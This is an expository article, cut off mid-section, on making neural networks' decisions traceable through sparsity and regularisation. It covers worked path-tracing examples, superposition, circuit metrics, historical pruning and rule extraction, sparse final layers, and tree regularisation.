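# Regularising feedforward layers so that a neural network's decisions can be traced

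## What it means to trace a decision through a feedforward layer

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. A feedforward layer, one of its standard parts, multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second table. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect each of these steps, but a network of useful size has so many that nobody can say which ones produced a given answer. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to make decisions easier to trace by using training methods that favour fewer connections, fewer active units or a simpler structure, which is a form of regularisation. Whether this helps depends on what counts as tracing a decision, and researchers have meant several different things by that.

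### One layer by hand

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, write the layer as

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are added constants (biases), and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each row of $W_1$ and the matching column of $W_2$ belong to one hidden unit, or neuron. A neuron's activation is the output of $\sigma$ for that neuron.

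Take a layer with two inputs, three neurons, one output and no biases, and give it the input (1, 2):

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The output is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. Six paths lead from an input through a neuron to the output, and four of them are active, because B is inactive. Each active path contributes its input times the two weights on that path. The first input adds 2 through A and 1 through C, which makes 3. The second adds 4 through A and subtracts 2 through C, which makes 2. The four contributions sum to 5, so they fully account for the decision.

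The trace explains only one decision. If the input changes to (3, 1), neuron C becomes inactive, neuron B has an activation of 2, and the output becomes 8 + 10 = 18. B contributes 10 of that 18, though it contributed nothing to the first output.

### Counting the paths

Adding another row of neurons gives a network with four inputs, two rows of four neurons and one output. If every unit connects to every unit in the row below, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths from an input to the output, over 36 weights. If every unit keeps only two incoming weights, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, over 18 weights. Halving the weights cuts the number of paths by a factor of eight, and each further row would widen the gap because each row multiplies the number of paths. Even a single layer of realistic size, with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, has four million paths to each output number.

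Sparse activations also reduce the number of active paths. Suppose the small network keeps all 36 weights, but only one neuron in each row is active on any one input. Then 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 paths are active, fewer than the eight above. However, the next input may activate a different pair of neurons. There are sixteen possible pairs with four paths each, so all 64 paths can be used over many inputs, whereas sparse weights leave the same eight paths for every input.

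*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover the whole network. Activation sparsity mainly helps with local explanations, while weight sparsity makes global explanations at least conceivable.

### Neurons with several meanings

A path with few steps can still be unreadable, because its neurons may not stand for anything a person would recognise. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that intervening on the neuron's activation changes the behaviour connected with each concept.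 *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes layers that contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single concept, and reports that neurons in the first feedforward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Someone who traces an answer back to a polysemantic neuron learns that it fired, but still has to work out which concept it was responding to.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features (properties of the input), is superposition. This is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the required conditions as far fewer features active at once than there are neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues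 (2026) give a small example that stores two on/off features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first feature, ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second, and the scheme fails only when both are on and cancel. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, that happens once in 10,000 inputs on average, and the expected error is a fiftieth of what it would be if the network stored one feature perfectly and dropped the other. Mixing features can therefore reduce a network's error as long as the features are rare. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were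 enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they treat superposition in large language models as unproven. If the hypothesis is right, making neurons readable by giving each concept its own neuron reduces the number of concepts that a layer of the same width can store.

### Where the layer sits in a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Every transformer layer has an attention part, which moves and combines information between token positions, followed by a feedforward layer, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

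$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{Feedforward}(h')$$

By the last layer the vector is the token's initial embedding plus everything that every part has added along the way. This running sum is the residual stream. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues note is close to a constant factor once the input is fixed.)

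Each neuron's contribution is added to the running sum, so one can ask how much a particular neuron added to the final score for a word. But every later part of the network reads the whole sum, so a neuron in an early layer can affect the output directly or through any combination of later layers, which makes its effect harder to trace. If a signal can either pass through or skip each of twelve feedforward layers, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible routes, without counting those through individual neurons or attention heads.

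The neurons are still the natural units to examine when tracing a decision, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and so gives it a distinct role in the calculation. Nothing singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow earlier work in calling the neurons a privileged basis for this reason.

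Many recent models alter the layer. Llama 3 uses a gated version, which multiplies two weighted sums together before applying the second matrix. DeepSeek-V3 divides the layer into experts, which run only for the tokens a router sends them.

### Two meanings of "decision path"

In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, each unit takes input from one fixed patch of the picture. A fully connected layer has no constraint on its connectivity, and İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, give this as the reason it is hard to say what its units respond to. They left the connectivity unconstrained and analysed a finished network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy on test images. They ran the training images through it, recorded the activations, and sorted the activation patterns of each of the last two hidden layers into clusters, 30 for the convolutional layer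 and 15 for the fully connected layer after it. They define a decision path as the sequence of clusters that an image passes through.

Four such paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, and the average image along each showed a different way of writing a zero. Rare paths contained unusual cases, such as a few images classed as 0 that had come through a cluster leading almost exclusively to 6. These paths compactly summarise which inputs the network treats alike, but they contain no weights and don't necessarily reveal the reason for an answer. When İrsoy and Alpaydın did the same with photographs of faces, hair colour distinguished the two clusters that led to the label "rosy cheeks".

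Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace a decision by running one input through a trained network and working backwards from the output. A neuron in the last hidden layer joins the path if its activation times its outgoing weight is large enough to matter for the output. A neuron one layer down joins if it passes a large enough product to a neuron already on the path, and so on back to the inputs. They repeat this for many inputs and merge the resulting paths into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer.

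The derived path depends on which contributions count as "large enough", and Seidel and Borghoff give no general value for that threshold. In the worked layer above, a threshold of 2 keeps neuron A (contribution 6) and drops C (−1). Among A's inputs, it keeps the second (2) and drops the first (1), so the derived path runs from the second input through A to the output. But counting both routes, the first input added 3 to the output and the second only 2, so the path omits the input that contributed more. A threshold of 1 would have kept all four live paths, with no simplification. Seidel and Borghoff built a working prototype, but the word "equivalent" in their title is too strong for any threshold that discards contributions like these. Ordinary networks have many small contributions, which is the reason for training a network to have fewer.

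### Penalties and constraints

Zhang and colleagues call methods like these two passive, since they start from a trained network. Active methods change the architecture or the training, and most of them, according to the survey, take the form of regularisation terms. Training ordinarily adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network fits its data. Regularisation in its simplest form adds a second term:

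$$\text{total} = \text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The researcher picks $\lambda$, which sets how much fit the network should give up for a given reduction in the penalty.

The obvious penalty for tracing is the number of non-zero weights, known as L0, which is 9 in the worked layer. Training follows slopes, and L0's slope is zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it directly. For example, shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count at 9. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 14 here. Its slope has the same size for every non-zero weight, so it pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones. Barez and colleagues give this reasoning for sparse autoencoders, which are add-on networks that re-express a trained network's activations, and it also applies to the trained network's own weights.

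Training can lower a soft penalty on size without producing the sparsity the researcher wanted. Suppose the L1 penalty applies to the activations of the layer in the worked example, which sum to 4. If training halves neuron A's incoming weights and doubles its outgoing weight, A's activation drops from 3 to 1.5 and its contribution stays at 6. The penalty falls from 4 to 2.5, but no neuron has become inactive. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in sparse autoencoders, where the standard remedy is to fix the length of the outgoing weight vectors.

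Hard constraints directly limit the number of nonzero weights or activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) start with a dense network and gradually tighten the limit, keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. TopK does the same for activations, keeping only the K largest. The researcher therefore knows the count in advance but learns only afterwards how much the constraint increases the loss. With a soft penalty, the researcher uses $\lambda$ to set the trade-off between loss and sparsity, and doesn't know the resulting count in advance.

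### Yardsticks for tracing

Most recent work measures progress using circuits, small subsets of neurons and connections that carry out one behaviour. The first measure is circuit size. Gao and colleagues delete parts of a model until they have the smallest circuit that still reaches a target loss on a simple task, then count its edges (non-zero weights). For example, a neuron that reads from one channel of the residual stream and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. Arora and colleagues count nodes instead, treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and let the circuit differ between inputs. Sizes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits checking that a person could understand it.

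A small circuit is worthless if it leaves out what the model really does. Testing for this requires ablation, replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average. Let $m$ be some score of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Arora and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

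where "nothing" means that every node is ablated. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit removed and everything else left in place. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness. In the worked layer, with $m$ as the output and ablation to zero, neuron A alone gives 6/5 = 1.2 for faithfulness and −1/5 = −0.2 for completeness. The overshoot comes from leaving out C, which was pulling the other way.

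Usage varies here too, and some researchers call a circuit faithful only if it passes both tests. Few circuits pass cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour. Ablation is also imperfect, since an average can hide what a neuron was doing on particular inputs. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the behaviour persists.

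Circuit scores don't measure whether the neurons mean anything. To assess that, researchers use automated descriptions. A program, usually another language model, describes a neuron based on the inputs that activate it most. Researchers then score the description on how well it predicts when the neuron fires. This method is practical for thousands of neurons, but it is the least reliable measure on its own. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to describe and play no part in the computation. They also cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top-activating examples of random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those of trained neurons.

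The most direct test involves a person. A model is simulatable if someone can work through it in their head, from input to output, in a short time. Zhang and colleagues consider this too strict as a definition of interpretability, since the source code of Linux would fail it. In a less strict version, which Barez and colleagues include in their proposed standards, people see an explanation and then predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The score is the gain in accuracy over people who saw no explanation. Such studies are slow and expensive, and results depend on who the people are, so many papers use a proxy measure, such as the average path length of a decision tree that imitates the network.

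### What to hold equal

Each of these measures needs a comparison, usually with an ordinary dense network, and the apparent loss of accuracy depends on how the researcher matches the two. A dense weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights. A sparse matrix of the same shape, with one weight in a hundred non-zero, has the same total number of parameters but only 10,000 non-zero ones, so it will almost certainly do worse. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 at the same sparsity has as many non-zero weights as the dense one and far more positions to put them in, so it may well do better. But ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros too, so this larger matrix also needs a hundred times the compute.

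Published results follow this pattern. Gao and colleagues found that raising sparsity at a fixed total parameter count harmed capability, while enlarging the model at a fixed number of non-zero weights improved capability and made circuits smaller. Kong and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, split neurons into sparser ones without changing the number of non-zero parameters, and accuracy on logic tasks rose as polysemanticity fell. However, Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute than a dense model of equal capability, both in training and in use.

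Matching on loss is the fairest way to compare how readable two models are, because a weak model might have small circuits simply by doing less. This method assumes that two models with the same average loss have learned similar things. Gao and colleagues partly checked this assumption and found that most of the tokens their sparse models had trouble predicting were also hard for dense models.

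## Pruning networks until their connections can be read, 1989 to 2021

The earliest attempts to make networks readable used networks small enough to draw on a page, but even these were hard to follow. Around 1989, Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". Their remedy was pruning, which means removing unneeded parts of a trained network. They suggested that a user might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is right in all of them.

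### Deciding what to remove

Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit (an input or a neuron) as the rise in the network's error when that unit is missing. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid that, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient $\alpha$, which is 1 for a working unit and 0 for a missing one, and used the slope of the error at $\alpha = 1$ as an estimate:

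$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i} \approx -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

The backward calculation used to train the weights also gives these slopes for all units at once. The procedure then removes the least relevant unit, retrains the network, and repeats this a preset number of times.

One of their toy problems shows why they didn't judge an input's importance by its weights alone. The network had four inputs. The first always agreed with the correct output, and the others had correlations with it of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. After training, the weights from the four inputs averaged 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which makes the second input look fairly important. But the inputs' estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. The weights reflected the correlations in the data, although the network needed only the first input.

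In another problem, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. Training produced one neuron for the rule, with a relevance of 1.49, and one for the exception, with a relevance of 0.17. Removing the exception neuron leaves a network that a person can describe in one short sentence and is right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. In a third problem, the network had to tell eastbound toy trains from westbound ones using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. Ordinary training used nearly all seven. Pruning to two inputs found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while removing inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time.

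Mozer and Smolensky decided against adding a penalty to the loss because they found the two terms hard to balance and training often settled on a poor compromise. Other researchers added one anyway, and their results depended a good deal on the shape of the penalty.

### Why L1 produces exact zeros and L2 does not

The most common penalty on weights is L2, the sum of their squares. It makes weights smaller but almost never makes them zero, whereas L1 does produce zeros. A single weight is enough to see why. Suppose that the data alone would put the weight at 0.3, with a loss of $\tfrac12(w-0.3)^2$, and that the penalty has a strength of 0.5:

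$$\text{L2:}\quad \tfrac12(w-0.3)^2+\tfrac12(0.5)\,w^2 \qquad\qquad \text{L1:}\quad \tfrac12(w-0.3)^2+0.5\,|w|$$

The L2 total is lowest at $w = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2$, and the L1 total is lowest at exactly 0. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003. The L2 penalty rises by only 0.000025, so the L2 total falls, but the L1 penalty rises by 0.005, so the L1 total rises. The penalties differ because the square of a small weight is negligible compared with its absolute value. Even an L2 penalty 200 times as strong would leave the weight at about 0.003 rather than at 0.

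L1 also shrinks every weight it keeps by the same amount, which worsens the fit to the data. For example, a weight that would be 2 without the penalty becomes 1.5.

Masumi Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting, a Japanese method of the 1990s, uses an L1 penalty but includes a step meant to reverse the shrinking of strong weights. *A New Method to Prune the Neural Network* (Wan, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2000) describes the method in three steps. Training first "forgets" all weights, moving each towards zero by a constant amount per update, until a rough skeleton of the network remains. Next, an extra penalty pushes every neuron's activation towards either 0 or 1, so that the neuron can stand for a yes or a no. Finally, the forgetting continues only for weights below a threshold, which lets the strong ones recover.

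In *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994) wrote that rules were hard to get out of networks because nobody could interpret the hidden neurons. The second step addresses this problem. They used the method to find logical formulas that separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. In Ishikawa's 1996 grant report, *Discovery of Rules by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, three rules, each using at most three measurements, accounted for 148 of 150 irises, and four rules with two inputs each accounted for all 215 thyroid patients. Ishikawa chose the penalty's strength with a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity, but found that the resulting rules still weren't suitably simple. Ishikawa therefore also trained several networks with a cap on the number of inputs per hidden neuron and kept the one that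 fitted best.

### From a pruned network to written rules

The most fully documented example from this period is a system for finding rules in databases, which Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, trained with a penalty of Setiono's:

$$P = \varepsilon_1 \sum \frac{\beta w^2}{1+\beta w^2} + \varepsilon_2 \sum w^2$$

Both sums run over all the weights, incoming and outgoing. The first term comes close to counting them. With $\beta = 10$, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the sum, a weight of 1 adds 0.91 and a weight of 3 adds 0.99, so a large weight adds hardly more than a medium one. Setiono writes in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks* that the first term discourages unnecessary connections and the second stops the remaining weights from growing too large. But both terms have zero slope at zero, like L2, so training leaves many tiny weights, and a separate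 pruning step has to delete them.

The pruning step removes an incoming weight if its product with the neuron's largest outgoing weight is small enough, and an outgoing weight if the weight itself is small enough. If no weight meets either condition, it removes the incoming weight with the smallest product. The network then trains again, and the cycle repeats as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level, here 90%.

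Lu and colleagues tested this on invented personal records with nine attributes, such as age, salary and make of car. In one task, a person belonged to Group A if they were under 40 and earned 50,000 to 100,000, were 40 to 59 and earned 75,000 to 125,000, or were 60 or over and earned 25,000 to 75,000. They trained a network with four hidden neurons on 1,000 slightly noisy examples, each coded as 86 yes/no inputs plus a constant. Pruning cut the network's connections from 386, by the paper's count, to 17, and left three hidden neurons and seven inputs. A fully connected network of the size described would have 356 connections, not 386.

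Lu and colleagues say that even with 17 connections, it was still very difficult to state how the network's outputs depended on its inputs, because a neuron with seven yes/no inputs can receive 128 different patterns and its activation can take any value between −1 and 1. They therefore grouped each neuron's activations into a few clusters and checked that the network stayed accurate when they replaced each activation with its cluster's average. The three neurons needed three, two and three values, which makes 18 combinations, few enough to list with the network's answer for each.

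The list shows, for example, that the answer is Group A whenever the second neuron is at 0 and the third is at −1. The second neuron is at 0 only for people who are under 40 and earn less than 100,000. The third is at −1 for anyone who earns no commission, and also for people of 60 or over who earn at least 25,000. Nobody under 40 can be in that older group, so this combination gives one rule, which assigns people to Group A if they are under 40, have a salary below 100,000 and earn no commission. The other combinations gave three more rules. Only people with salaries below 75,000 receive commission in these data, and given that fact, the four rules are exactly equivalent to the definition used to generate the data. C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, produced 18 rules for the same task.

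The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training records and all 1,000 test records correctly, compared with 98.7% and 96.0% for C4.5. Across eight such tasks, the pruned networks scored between 90.9% and 100% on test records. They beat C4.5 on three tasks, tied on one and lost on four. Lu and colleagues say that the networks were more accurate before pruning but don't give the figures, so the accuracy lost to pruning is unknown here. They note that the 90% threshold largely determined the final accuracy, and a user who wanted higher accuracy could stop pruning earlier and accept longer rules. Setiono and Liu (1995) report in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, published the same year, that extracted rules preserve the high accuracy of the original networks.

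These tasks suited the method because each had a fairly short definition. On harder data, some neurons kept too many inputs after pruning. For each such neuron, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trained a small additional network to predict its clustered activation, pruned that network too, and repeated this until every neuron had few inputs. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, instead added a term to the loss that pushes the activation patterns of different inputs further apart. This gave fewer rules on four public data sets without reducing accuracy.

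### Does pruning make the units of a deep network meaningful?

By the late 2010s people pruned networks mainly to save memory and energy. They could often delete nine tenths of the weights of a large image classifier without making it less accurate. If those weights had only been obscuring a simpler calculation, deleting them should have made the network easier to understand. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning does this, makes no difference, or makes the network harder to understand by forcing many concepts into less space.

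They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. In each round they deleted the 20% of the remaining weights that were closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. With this "lottery ticket" procedure, the network can learn something new at its smaller size. The procedure removes connections but not units, so the pruned network could have as many meaningful units as the original.

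To count the meaningful units, they used the method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It runs the network on images in which people have labelled every pixel with colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the regions where the unit is most active and compares them with the regions that carry a given label. If the overlap is more than 5% of the combined area, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. This is a lenient test, but Bau and colleagues had found that different training techniques significantly changed how interpretable the units were by this measure.

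Frankle and Bau found that pruning did not clearly increase the number of concept detectors, at any level of sparsity, among the 2,048 units they examined near the output. Across three separately trained networks, accuracy and the number of detectors stayed level until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. With 10% left, accuracy was about one percentage point lower, and detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts.

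This result is evidence against the idea that unnecessary weights make units hard to interpret. Frankle and Bau didn't measure decision paths, so pruning may still be a way to shorten them. A network with a sixth of its original connections and equally meaningful units has far fewer paths to follow. The experiment covered only one architecture and one pruning method, and Frankle and Bau thought that removing whole units might give a different result.

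### Drawing the whole calculation

In 2020, researchers posted a study on an online forum in which they examined the paths through a pruned network. The original network recognised handwritten digits with just over 95% accuracy, using two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 26,432 weights. Lottery-ticket pruning cut it to 539 weights, about 2%, and accuracy fell to 90.5%. The researchers then drew every remaining multiplication, addition and nonlinear step as a graph with 963 nodes and 1,173 edges. The graph was complete and exact, but they still found it hard to learn anything from it.

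The first layer was easier to understand when the researchers drew it as pictures instead of a graph. Each neuron in it connects directly to pixels, so they could show the neuron's weights as a small picture. Some of these pictures had clear shapes and others looked like random dots. The researchers also drew a separate graph for each digit, with lines whose thickness showed the values flowing through on one particular image. They could see, for example, that the network rejected "0" for an image of a 1 largely because of one neuron that responds to ink in the middle.

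Since the pictures were about as easy to read with many weights as with few, the researchers tried pruning only the later layers. The resulting network kept 95% of its weights, but its graphs were much simpler than the sparser network's and its accuracy was higher, at 93.5%. Judged by its number of weights, it would have seemed far less interpretable. It also gave the digit 2 a constant score, so it answered "2" whenever the evidence for every other digit was weak enough.

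A reader who studied the published drawings noticed that the network recognised a digit mostly by ruling out the others, and suggested that it told a 7 from a 1 by the ink near the bottom edge. The images in this collection are centred on each digit's centre of mass. A 7 is top-heavy, so centring moves it down and its foot gets closer to the bottom edge than a 1 ever does. If so, the cue came from how the images were prepared and has little to do with how people see a 7. Discoveries like this make tracing worthwhile, but this one was one person's reading of the drawings, and nobody tested it by changing the images.

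The method failed on a small convolutional network. The researchers pruned the network to 187 weights, which reduced its accuracy to 80%, but the graph for a single digit still had 1,659 points because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

### Making only the final layer sparse

The third approach was to trace only the last step of a network's computation. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, changed only this step in a trained network. In it, one weight matrix turns the final activations, called deep features, into a score for each class. In ResNet-50, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes draws on all 2,048 features, so this layer has about two million weights.

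They replaced this layer with one fitted by the elastic net, a method from statistics that combines L1 and L2. In its simplest version, for predicting a number $y$ from features $x$ over $N$ examples, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{\top}\beta+\beta_0-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights and $\alpha$ sets the mix. The L1 part produces the zeros. Fitting starts with a $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero and then lowers it in stages, which gives a whole series of layers, known as the regularisation path, from empty to dense. The researcher can look at the accuracy of each and pick one, so the awkward balance that put Mozer and Smolensky off penalties becomes a choice made afterwards. Because the features are fixed, each fit is also a convex problem, which means that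 training can't get stuck in a poor compromise. Wong and colleagues wrote a solver that computes the path for ImageNet in hours on one graphics processor, and chose the sparsest layer within 5% of the best accuracy on held-out data.

For ImageNet, that layer used only 20 to 30 features per class. The table compares its accuracy with that of the dense layer. It also gives the results when Wong and colleagues limited each layer to its most heavily weighted features, ten per class for images and five for text.

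| Task | Dense, all features | Dense, top features only | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten types of scene | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

The sparse layer's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about six percentage points on scenes to a gain of more than four on insults. The benefit of sparsity is clearest on film reviews. The dense layer does little better than chance using only its five largest weights, and still scores 91.3% without them, so those weights explain almost nothing of what it does. In the sparse layer, the top five features account for the whole result.

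Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. They showed paid online workers pictures representing five features that the layer used for one class, along with the features' weights but not the name of the class, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of the gap between the layers must arise because five features are about a fifth of those the sparse layer uses for a class, but a tiny share of those the dense layer uses.

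The sparse layer also exposed a flaw in a language model that others had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment. Such words were now prominent among the features that counted as evidence against toxicity. Wong and colleagues tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. The prediction changed to "not toxic" in 74% of cases for the sparse version and 62% for the original dense version. The original model therefore had the same flaw, though it was much harder to see in the dense layer's weights. In ImageNet, more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes disappeared when the researchers set a single feature to zero.

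Both layers used the same features, though, so sparsity could only select among them. Workers found a recognisable pattern in the sparse layer's features in 20% more cases, which suggests that it selected the more readable ones, but it couldn't make an obscure feature clear. Its decision path is also only one step long, and it is still just as hard to follow how the network computes each feature from the pixels or words. As with Frankle and Bau's pruned networks, removing most of the connections in question reduced these models' accuracy modestly and did not make the remaining neurons more meaningful.

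## Training networks to resemble small decision trees, 2017 to 2021

A pruned network has fewer connections, but tracing a decision through them still requires arithmetic at every neuron. A decision tree requires almost none, because each of its tests is a yes/no question about a single input, such as whether a patient is over 64. Researchers had fitted trees to finished networks since the 1990s, but ordinary training does not encourage tree-like behaviour, so a small tree usually imitates the network badly. Networks with very different weights can often reach similar accuracy. *Beyond Sparsity*, by Wu, Hughes and colleagues, introduced tree regularisation, a training penalty that favours weights whose behaviour a small tree can imitate.

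### Penalising the number of questions

To compute the penalty, the method first runs the training inputs through the current network and records its yes/no answers. It then fits a decision tree to those answers rather than to the correct ones, so that the tree imitates the network, including its mistakes. Finally, it counts how many questions each input passes through in the tree before reaching an answer, and takes the average. This average path length, $\Omega(W)$, depends on the network's weights $W$ and replaces L1 or L2 as the penalty added to the loss.

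Suppose the first question in a tree settles 60 of 100 inputs, a second settles 30 of the remaining 40, and a third settles the last 10. The average path length is

$$\frac{60\times 1 + 30\times 2 + 10\times 3}{100} = 1.5$$

Another tree with three questions might send every input through the first question and then through one of the other two, for an average of 2 questions per input. Both trees are the same size, but someone checking a typical case has fewer questions to follow in the first tree. Wu and colleagues chose the average for this reason. A penalty on the total number of questions would be large for a tree that is short for most inputs and long for a few unusual ones.

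Suppose the third question in the first tree separates eight inputs that the network answers "yes" from two that it answers "no". If training changes those two answers to "yes", the tree no longer needs the third question, and the average number of questions per input falls to 1.4. This loses at most two correct answers in 100, and the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, determines whether the smaller average outweighs that loss.

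### A second network to supply the slope

Training can't use this penalty directly, for the same reason it can't use L0. A tiny change in one weight usually changes none of the network's yes/no answers, so the tree stays the same and the penalty's slope is zero. A slightly larger change may flip an answer and alter the tree abruptly.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network, the surrogate, to predict the average path length. Its input is the complete list of the first network's weights, and its output $\hat\Omega$ is a smooth function of them, so it has a slope that training can follow. The surrogate learns from $J$ examples, each of which pairs a list of weights $W_j$ with its true average path length:

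$$\min_{\xi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j,\xi)\right)^2+\varepsilon\lVert\xi\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the surrogate's own weights, and the last term keeps them small. Wu and colleagues used 50 examples for toy problems and 100 for real data.

Examples for training the surrogate are scarce at first, because each training step of the main network supplies only one, and the list of weights can have thousands of entries. The researchers added more by computing the path length for random weights and for unregularised networks trained from other starting points. Later in training, the main network's weights have changed so much that early examples are no longer informative, so the researchers retrained the surrogate using only examples from recent epochs (passes through the data). On a speech task, an epoch that included this retraining took 3,977 seconds, compared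 with 2,116 for an L2 penalty. Retraining once every 25 epochs reduced the average to 2,191 seconds per epoch.

The first test of tree regularisation used a feedforward network that had to separate two classes of points in a square, with a curved boundary between them. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the network's boundary into a straight line, which fitted badly. Tree regularisation produced a boundary made of horizontal and vertical pieces, which was more accurate at average path lengths below five. A neuron can draw a slanted line with only two weights, but a tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it needs many comparisons to approximate the same line in steps. A network with few or small weights can therefore still need a large tree to approximate it.

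### Results for sepsis and HIV

The medical networks were recurrent, meaning they read a patient's record one time step at a time and carried a summary forward. The penalty applies to them unchanged because it depends only on a model's inputs and outputs. One data set held hourly measurements for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the network predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. The other covered 53,236 people with HIV and 15 outcomes.

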